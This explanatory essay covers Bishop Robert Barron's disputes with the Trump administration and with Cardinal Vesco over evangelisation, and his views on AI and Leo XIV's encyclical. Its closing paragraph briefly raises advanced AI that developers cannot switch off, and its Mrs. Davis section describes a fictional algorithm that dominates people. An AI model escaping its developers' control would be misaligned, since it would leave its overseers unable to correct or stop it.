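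He returned to the subject on Fox News in late May, when he accused the "Catholic Left" of demonising the administration and complained that people who praise dialogue stop wanting it when the other side is conservative. "If there are points of disagreement", he said, whether over immigration or the war with Iran, "let's talk about it".

The theologian Matthew Shadle answered him in *February Grab Bag*, which he wrote in May despite its title. Shadle argued that Barron's fellow bishops, Catholic journalists and activists had been trying to have this conversation for months by pointing to specific abuses immigration agents had committed, and that Barron had dismissed their criticism as demonisation. Shadle listed several cases from the previous week alone. In one, a federal judge ruled that the prosecution of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported to El Salvador, was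 vindictive and threw out the charges. In another, an immigration officer faced charges of assault and false reporting after shooting a Venezuelan man during the Minnesota operation.

Shadle also challenged a story Barron had told on Fox. Members of the commission had joined a call with administration officials, including Tom Homan, who oversees Trump's border policy. Homan said he had come out of retirement twice because of the harm an open border does, especially to children whom traffickers exploit or the government loses track of. Barron found this "very moving".

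The claim about lost children comes from a 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security. About 448,000 children who had arrived without their parents went through the government's placement process between 2019 and 2023. The immigration agency had not yet sent some 291,000 of them a notice to appear in court, and about 32,000 others received a notice but did not appear. According to the report, the agency could not account for where these children were. Shadle points out that a child who has never received a court notice is not necessarily missing, and may be living with an aunt at a known address.

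He is right that the figures do not show mass trafficking, but he goes too far in calling the claim "simply made up", because the same report warned that the agency had no assurance the children were safe from trafficking or forced labour. Even so, the episode supports the objection to Barron's seat on the commission better than general remarks about partisanship do. The commission put Barron on a call with the official in charge of the policy, and he repeated on national television what he had heard on the call, without the other side's reply.

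Shadle found a similar problem in the earlier statement, in which Barron credited Nick Shirley, a right-wing journalist, with breaking the case of fraud among Somali immigrants in Minnesota in December 2025. Federal prosecutors had already charged the ringleader of the largest scheme in September 2022. Shadle concluded that Barron is "increasingly a source of scandal in the Church". His conclusion is harsh, but the factual corrections behind it are mostly sound.

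### “The president owes the Pope an apology”

In April 2026 Trump publicly attacked Pope Leo XIV. The next morning Barron called the remarks "entirely inappropriate and disrespectful" and said that the president owed the pope an apology. He added that it was the pope's prerogative to set out Catholic doctrine and the principles of the moral life.

In the same statement, Barron also wrote that no president in his lifetime had been more dedicated to defending religious freedom, and that he was very grateful for the administration's outreach to Catholics. He suggested that serious Catholics in the government meet Vatican officials instead of arguing on social media.

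The Catholic Herald described him as an ally of the administration who stops short of overt political support, and the statement fits that description. It counts against the charge that he will not criticise Trump at all, but he criticised how the president had spoken about the pope and did not address the policies they disagreed about.

He has a theological reason for doing so. Catholics have long distinguished between a moral principle, which the Church teaches with authority, and its application to a particular case, on which, as Barron put it, "people of good will can and do disagree". He also applies this distinction to war. According to Shadle, he argued that same month that the Church should not criticise the president's judgments about war. The *Catechism*, the official summary of Catholic teaching, does leave it to those responsible for the common good to decide whether a war is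 just.

But popes and bishops have never taken this to mean that they must keep quiet. A bishop can leave a decision to the president and still say it was a bad one. The distinction also helps Barron less with immigration than with war, because while the number of migrants to admit is a question of application, whether officers may lie about a shooting is not.

### Does the Church exist to convert people?

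Barron's other long-running argument is with Catholics who are uneasy about conversion. *Bishop Barron's Conversion Debate With the Vatican Is Significant* (Fox, 2026) traces it to 2019, when Barron told young Jesuits that their order had embraced social justice "a bit too one-sidedly". He said that unbelievers serve the poor too, so social justice cannot be enough for evangelisation.

The dispute over evangelisation flared up in 2023, when Américo Aguiar, the Lisbon auxiliary bishop organising World Youth Day, said the event was not meant to convert anyone. Barron objected. Austen Ivereigh, a biographer of Pope Francis, replied that Francis understood evangelisation as witness through hospitality, service of the poor and a life lived by the Beatitudes. The progressive columnist Michael Sean Winters quoted that passage in his own criticism of Barron. Catholic World Report's *Two Visions of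 “Evangelization”* took Barron's side, and contrasted an outlook based on "fraternity and synodality" with one rooted in the tradition since the early Church.

Part of the trouble is that "proselytism" in current Catholic usage means winning converts by pressure or other improper means, while many people use it for any attempt to convert someone. In a September 2026 interview with EWTN, Barron said he wished the Church would drop the word, and recalled that Pope Francis had once defined it to him as "obnoxious evangelization". A new Vatican document on relations with other religions had prompted the interview, and Barron thought such texts should put more weight on proclamation. He said he was all in favour of kindness and tolerance, and added, "But we also announce Jesus".

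Two weeks later he was in Rome. *Bishop Barron meets Pope Leo XIV at Vatican* (Mares, 2026) reports that he had a private audience with Leo on 1 October, his first extended conversation alone with any pope. Barron said they had covered "a lot of different topics". The audience is a sign of access to the pope, but not necessarily of agreement with him.

The next dispute began in late October, after the Belgian outlet CathoBel published an interview with Cardinal Jean-Paul Vesco on the 23rd. Vesco, a Dominican, is Archbishop of Algiers, where Catholics are a tiny minority in a Muslim country. He said that since Algeria's independence his Church had tried to take part in the life of the country and avoid becoming a closed community. "We are the Church of this people", he said. It was "not a proselytizing Church, not a Church that is there to convert", and it hoped to be one of the people's constituent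 parts. He also called some forms of proselytism a poison in relations between the monotheistic religions, because they work by discrediting the other person's beliefs.

Barron answered on X that another cardinal had come out with a "puzzling take on evangelization", to which he responded, "Excuse me, but…what?" He quoted Christ's command in Matthew's Gospel to make disciples of all nations, and commented, "Sure sounds like conversion to me". According to InfoVaticana's *Barron responde al cardenal Vesco* (2026), the fullest account of the post, he added that Saint Paul went to Corinth and Athens to announce that Jesus had risen from the dead, not to listen or set up discussion groups. Barron agreed that nobody should evangelise in a bullying or disrespectful way, but warned against giving up evangelisation for that reason. He said he would "resign and get an honest job" if he really thought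 the Church did not exist to bring people to Christ.

Accounts date the post to either 28 or 29 October, and both are right, because it went up at about 7.19 pm on 28 October in Minnesota, when it was already the 29th in Europe. The time is encoded in the ID number that X gave the post. The post had more than 600,000 views within a day.

Barron made a mistake in it by putting in quotation marks a line saying that Christians should approach other religions through fraternity instead of seeking conversions. CathoBel traced the line to the introduction of an article on another site, Ad Vaticanum, whose writer was summarising Cardinal Vesco. CathoBel also complained that "not there to convert" described the Church in Algeria, but critics had applied it to the Church everywhere. InfoVaticana's *Vesco reafirma su postura sobre las conversiones* (2026), from a conservative Spanish site with little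 sympathy for Vesco, accepted both corrections as relevant.

Algerian law forbids attempts to convert Muslims, and other defenders of the cardinal argued that an archbishop who announced that as his goal would endanger his own people. Patrick Neve reports this defence in his Catholic Herald column *Cardinal Vesco’s remarks expose the dangers of ‘beige Catholicism’* (2026), which borrows Barron's old phrase, but he sides with Barron.

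Barron misquoted Vesco but was not far wrong about his views. Prudence probably explains some of Vesco's caution, but he has since made clear that he also holds the view on principle. In a Facebook post after the row began, he wrote that believers of the three monotheistic religions have "something better to do than try to convert one another", and that they should respect each other's faith and accept that they will not fully understand it. He appealed to the interreligious meetings at Assisi under John Paul II, the declaration on human fraternity that Francis signed in Abu Dhabi in 2019, and Leo's silent prayer in the Great Mosque of Algiers. InfoVaticana's *El cardenal Vesco rechaza una Iglesia orientada a convertir a los musulmanes* (2026) found similar statements from 2018 and 2022, though in 2018 he added that his Church welcomed people who freely chose to become Catholics.

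The Vatican's view is harder to determine. On 22 October, the day before Vesco's interview appeared, its doctrinal office published *Venite ad me*, a 144-paragraph text on handing on the faith, which Leo had approved in August. Fox, a catechist who writes from the Catholic left, argues that Vesco described the same approach as this document, and that Barron's real disagreement is therefore with Rome. The document presents faith first as "a form of ecclesial life" that a person gradually enters, and only secondarily as information. It names holiness, closeness and a preference for the poor as the forms of witness that pass faith on. It also repeats what Benedict XVI said in 2007, and Francis after him, that the Church grows by attraction and not by proselytism.

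Fox's concern extends beyond Algeria to American parishes and schools, which he thinks treat Catholic social teaching as less binding than the rules on worship and sex. If the Church attracts people by how its members live, a Church that neglects the poor is hardly evangelising.

Fox is fair enough to quote the texts that support Barron. Paul VI wrote in 1975 that even the finest witness is ineffective in the long run without a clear proclamation of Jesus. In 2007 the Vatican's doctrinal office, under Benedict, insisted that evangelisation aims at people's conversion "to Christ and to the Catholic faith". John Paul II taught in his encyclical *Redemptoris missio* (1990) that proclamation has permanent priority in mission and that dialogue cannot replace it.

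These texts are difficult to reconcile with Vesco's Facebook post. When Benedict and Francis said that the Church grows by attraction, they assumed that it should want to gain members and were describing how. Vesco goes further by describing a Church that is not "there to convert". *Venite ad me* also leaves the question open, since it calls itself a set of "considerations" and disclaims any attempt to settle the matter.

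Fox also makes Barron sound more hostile to attraction than he is. Barron's own method at Word on Fire is to attract people with beauty first. He and *Venite ad me* agree on beginning with attraction and differ in emphasis over what comes next. The disagreement with Vesco is over whether anything has to come next.

Barron's supporters were less interested in these distinctions. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Vesco's contempt for the missionary martyrs* argued that if Vesco is right, the Church should remove the martyrs' names from its calendar. That argument is awkward to apply to the nineteen Catholics whom extremists killed in Algeria in the 1990s, including seven Trappist monks from Tibhirine. They had stayed out of loyalty to their Muslim neighbours and were not trying to convert them, and the Church beatified them in 2018.

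In Catholic Culture's *Bishop Barron Shouldn’t Have to Do This Alone*, Peter Wolfgang, who describes himself as a Trump-friendly Catholic, linked the quarrel to his wider complaint that many bishops fear the left. He called Barron the "standout exception, the usual one".

### Critics on the right

Some Catholics who praised the post still have serious reservations about Barron. Eric Sammons devoted a podcast episode to it, Crisis Magazine's *Bishop Barron Fires Back at a Cardinal* (2026), and called the rebuke exactly what the faithful had been begging their bishops for. In the same episode, he disagreed with Barron's hope that all may be saved and with an interview Barron gave in 2018 to Ben Shapiro, a conservative commentator and Orthodox Jew.

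Shapiro had asked what Catholicism teaches about his chances of salvation. Barron called Christ the "privileged route" and added that, according to the Second Vatican Council, people outside the Church can be saved. To traditionalists, "privileged" suggests that Christ is only the best of several routes, whereas in John's Gospel Jesus says that no one comes to the Father except through him. Sammons considers religious indifference, the belief that it hardly matters which faith a person holds, the deadliest crisis in the Church. On that view, Barron's phrase did damage even in a friendly conversation.

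Word on Fire's *What Bishop Barron Said to Ben Shapiro* complains, with some exasperation, that critics dismiss decades of evangelisation because of a book by Balthasar they have not read and a single phrase from a long interview they probably did not finish. The complaint about proportion is fair, but it does not settle whether the phrase was a good one.

Barron's position is consistent with the Council's if he meant that everyone who is saved is saved through Christ, including people who never knew it, but a listener could easily have missed that. Critics can also use Barron's own words against him. He told Vesco that the Church exists to bring people to Christ, yet when a Jewish host asked him directly about salvation, he did not invite the host to become a Christian. Barron would probably say that he was announcing Jesus "in a nonthreatening way" to a large audience that is mostly not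 Catholic. Vesco could say something similar about Algiers, where the risks are much greater.

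## What has he said about artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a small part of Barron's public work. He has discussed it mainly in two articles, a few podcast episodes and a warning about fake videos of himself. Other American bishops are more prominent on the subject. According to Catholic Standard's *'A tool in human hands'*, Bishop Oscar Cantú of San José chairs the bishops' task force on AI, and Barron was not among the four bishops in a roundtable on AI that the bishops' conference released on 29 November 2026.

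### An idol called Mrs. Davis

In May 2023 Barron wrote about *Mrs. Davis*, a very odd television series on the streaming service Peacock that was then his favourite show. The title character is an algorithm that knows almost everything and directs most people's lives. It is so helpful that people gratefully obey it and call it "mother". Sister Simone, a nun whose community lives off the grid, sets out to destroy it.

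In Word on Fire's *“Mrs. Davis” and Getting Off the Grid* (2023), Barron interpreted Mrs. Davis, the algorithm in the television series of that name, as an idol, something people have made and then treat as God. In his reading, it imitates God's power, knowledge and providence, but saps people's independence and creativity and discards people who are no longer useful. Simone, the nun who opposes it, says "Not she, it" when others call the algorithm "she".

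The programmer who invented Mrs. Davis had been pitching an advertising system to the restaurant chain Buffalo Wild Wings and was convinced it would also revolutionise the world. Barron blamed this hubris for the tyranny that followed and concluded that the idols people build "inevitably turn on us".

He acknowledged the objection that people also thought electricity, films and telephones threatened civilisation, and that AI might be just another tool. But he believed that something "qualitatively different" was happening. He argued that social media algorithms influence what people think and want, mostly without their noticing, for other people's economic and political benefit. "We're not using them; they're using us", he wrote. He advised readers to look up their screen time for the past week and compare it with the time they had spent praying.

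Barron's advice is sensible, but his argument that algorithms differ in kind from older media is weak. Newspapers and television also shaped what people wanted, often for the benefit of owners and advertisers. Algorithms do it more precisely and for more hours of the day. That could matter a great deal and still be a difference of degree. Barron also referred to "study after study" without naming any.

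He also talked with Brandon Vogt on Word on Fire's podcast about the series and the questions it raises about God and free will.

### Leo XIII and the machines

When Robert Prevost became pope in May 2025, he took the name Leo XIV partly in memory of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended workers during the Industrial Revolution. The 500th episode of Barron's podcast, released on 28 July (Word on Fire, 2025), addressed whether social teaching from that period could still guide a world of AI, robots and transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits.

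According to Word on Fire's outline, the episode, "Catholic Social Thought in the Age of AI", spent its first eighteen minutes mostly on principles, covering human dignity, the common good, solidarity and subsidiarity, and then sin. It then discussed the nature of AI, the relation between humanity and the machine, virtual companions, jobs and art. The outline doesn't summarise Barron's views on these subjects, but its notes link to a report of a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would eliminate or degrade 300 million jobs.

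Barron praised Pope Leo for setting out the Church's moral principles before discussing technology. In the same article, he described the principles as pairs that balance each other. Conservatives tend to like subsidiarity, the preference for more local forms of authority, and liberals tend to like solidarity, people's moral obligation to one another. He likewise paired private property with the "universal destination of goods", the belief that God meant the earth's goods for everyone.

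Under the second pair, for instance, a company could own the machines that automate its work, but the owners would not be entitled to keep all the gains. This rules out some extreme positions but does not determine how much of the gains the company owes to the workers it replaces. Barron's articles do not go into policy at that level.

### The fake Bishop Barron

By the summer of 2025, strangers were using AI to make fake videos of Barron. Catholic News Agency's *Bishop Barron warns about fake AI videos impersonating him* (2025) reports the warning he posted on 20 August. One video was about a supposed altercation in a Chicago restaurant. A woman told him how bad she felt about it, and he had to explain that he had not been in a restaurant there for about five years. In another, Pope Leo had supposedly summoned him to Rome for "high-level discussions", although his only contact with Leo at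 that point was a handshake. In a third, he seemed to recommend ways to "remove demons from your toilet".

Barron called the makers of the videos "fraudsters" who earned money from the advertisements shown with them. He said they were harming his reputation and defrauding people. The woman in his example had been upset about something that never happened, but he did not mention her losing any money.

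He told people not to watch the fakes, and to look for his own YouTube channel, the official Word on Fire channel or the blue check next to his name. Checking the source is good advice, although X sells blue checks to subscribers. His suggestion that anyone can spot a fake after "just a moment" is less reliable. The woman had not spotted hers, and some fakes are more believable than the one about toilets. The summons to Rome was plausible, for example, and Barron did have a private audience with Leo a little over a year later.

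### Would people miss work?

Soon after Christmas 2025, the podcast returned to AI in an episode titled "The Dangers of Life Becoming Too Easy". Word on Fire's notes begin with concerns that Bret Weinstein, an evolutionary biologist who professes no religion, raised on Joe Rogan's podcast. Weinstein worried that people have separated sex from having children, and that AI and robots may soon make having a job optional. Raising children and working have occupied most adults for most of history, and he suspected that people would lose something important if both became optional.

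The episode's topics included whether AI can replace "human genius", what limits its use should have, and why giving a gift requires work. That last topic fits Barron's career advice on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* in 2022, which was to find something you are good at, accept it as a gift from God and use it for the good of others. On this view, people who lose their jobs lose a way of being useful as well as their wages.

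In his article on Leo's encyclical, Barron followed John Paul II in writing that work engages the mind, will and body, and brings out abilities people did not know they had. He wrote that if AI eliminates millions of jobs, the powerful may profit, but the result for the working class would be "a moral and spiritual disaster".

This argument supports work more than it supports paid employment. A retired carpenter who makes furniture for his neighbours is working in Barron's sense, while someone with a pointless office job may hardly be working at all. If AI made societies rich enough to support people without jobs, much would depend on whether they found other ways to be useful. Weinstein worries that many would not, and the evidence from long-term unemployment is discouraging, though unemployed people usually also lack money and status.

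### His reading of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Georgetown University's *Pope Leo XIV Laid Out His Vision for AI* notes that Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. He wrote that the Church could not simply repeat Leo XIII's teaching and had to interpret the great trends of its own time, according to the text in Vatican Observatory's *Pope Leo XIV’s First Encyclical on Artificial Intelligence*. He presented the document at the Vatican on 25 May 2026. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that he chose the strong word "disarmed" to attract attention.

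Barron's article appeared on Fox News on 31 May. Most of it summarises the pope with approval, but Barron also makes some judgements of his own. First, he thinks "AI encyclical" is a bad name for the document. He feared it would end up like Paul VI's *Humanae vitae* (1968), which most people know only as the "birth control" encyclical. For Barron, the new encyclical's main theme is the nobility of human beings, whom God made in his own image and raised to a share in divine life through the Incarnation. He is probably right about the theology, but the nickname was hard to avoid because the subtitle includes the words "the Time of Artificial Intelligence".

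In Barron's summary, Leo contrasts two building projects from the Old Testament. The builders of the Tower of Babel acted from pride and without reference to God, and the project ended in disaster. Nehemiah rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem after the Babylonian exile by getting different groups to cooperate for God's glory. Leo thinks AI could follow either pattern. The danger is what Pope Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of valuing efficiency, control and results above human dignity.

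Barron says AI is good to the extent that it works as a tool for responsible people with a moral purpose, and bad to the extent that it dominates thought and action, "bending the properly human in the direction of the machine".

He then picks out the pope's concerns that he considers most important. One is that many people online care more about power than truth and can use AI to spread false or distorted stories. Another is that AI supplies information so easily that people mistake having it for understanding, which takes slow, patient work. He also mentions job losses, devices designed to be addictive, and the harm that time online does to mental health. The last is that AI tools collect so much data on people's movements, purchases and relationships that whoever holds it can predict and influence what they do.

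Some of this is more about the internet in general than about AI. Barron also overstates the evidence when he writes of a "tight correlation" between screen time and depression. Researchers disagree about how strong the link is, and unhappiness may lead people to spend more time on their screens.

In his article, Barron leaves out one of the encyclical's more specific warnings. NPR's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity* (2026) highlights a passage on chatbots, which can offer words of advice, friendship and even love. Leo grants that this is sometimes helpful but warns that it can create "the illusion of a relationship", especially for lonely people. Barron's podcast had covered virtual companions the year before, so he knew of the issue. It would have been a good example, because social media did not offer chatbots that simulate friendship.

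The test of whether AI is a tool or a master is easiest to apply when one person uses it for a clear purpose, such as a doctor reading a scan. It is harder to apply to profiling, where the AI is still a tool, but a company owns it and uses it on other people. Profiling fails the test only if the company is judged irresponsible, so the moral judgment depends mostly on the meaning of "responsible", which Barron doesn't define.

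### Is just war theory outdated?

Barron openly disagrees with the encyclical on one point, in its last chapter, on war and peace. He admired most of the chapter and related it to Augustine's *City of God*, which contrasts Rome's lust for domination with a society founded on the worship of a God who is love. Leo wants the Church to offer such an alternative now that, in Barron's summary, AI has made war more likely and more "efficient".

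But Barron was "puzzled" by one line in which, by his account, Leo calls just war theory "outdated". The theory, which goes back to Augustine, sets conditions for a war to be morally permissible. A legitimate authority must declare it as a last resort, its harm must be proportionate, and soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians. Barron agreed that weapons had changed so much since Augustine that applying the theory hastily would be naïve, but he still thought the criteria were sound and that governments should apply them with "particular rigor". He stressed that Augustine had meant them to limit war, not to excuse it.

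He had held this view for years. He told Fridman in 2022 that he was glad the Church had pacifists but glad that not everyone was one, because sometimes the only thing left to do is "fight manifest wickedness".

In practice he and the pope may not be far apart, since applying the criteria rigorously would rule out most wars. Their difference matters more on the question of who should apply them. Barron has argued that this judgement belongs mainly to governments, and a government that wants a war can usually persuade itself that the conditions are met. Calling the theory outdated would remove that excuse, but Barron has the better case here because doing so would also remove the standard by which critics can show that a particular war is unjust.

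He did not discuss how AI affects the criteria themselves. Armies can now use software to help choose targets, and someone has to decide whether a commander who relies on it has really distinguished soldiers from civilians.

### Machine minds and loss of control

In his two articles, Barron does not address whether a machine could think or be conscious. Other Catholics took up the question after the encyclical. In the National Catholic Register commentary *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment*, Hochschild (2026) denied that AI is conscious but said that people could no longer avoid asking what consciousness is.

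Barron's Thomism would give him a reason to deny that computers can understand. In his 2023 conference talk *Three Paths Beyond Scientism*, he offered the immateriality of the mind as one way out of scientism. He had told Fridman that mathematics is "an experience of the immaterial", because a pure number or equation is not tied to any place or time. Thomists traditionally go further and argue that a purely physical thing could not grasp such universal truths. On this view, a computer could process symbols but never understand them, because it is purely physical.

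The strongest reply is that thinking about something immaterial does not require an immaterial thinker. If neurons can grasp the number seven, it is not obvious why circuits never could. A Thomist would deny that neurons do this alone, so the argument about machines depends on an older one about human beings. Barron did not apply that older argument to machines in the interview, even though Fridman works on AI.

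His articles also do not consider whether developers could lose control of advanced AI. At the presentation of the encyclical, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described aspects of these systems as "mysterious, even unsettling" and said that researchers keep finding behaviour they do not fully understand. Barron comes closest to this concern when he compares Mrs. Davis with Frankenstein's monster, but he was writing about idolatry, and nearly everyone in the series obeys the algorithm willingly. People can correct that by changing what they worship or putting down their phones, but neither would do much about a system that its developers could not switch off.
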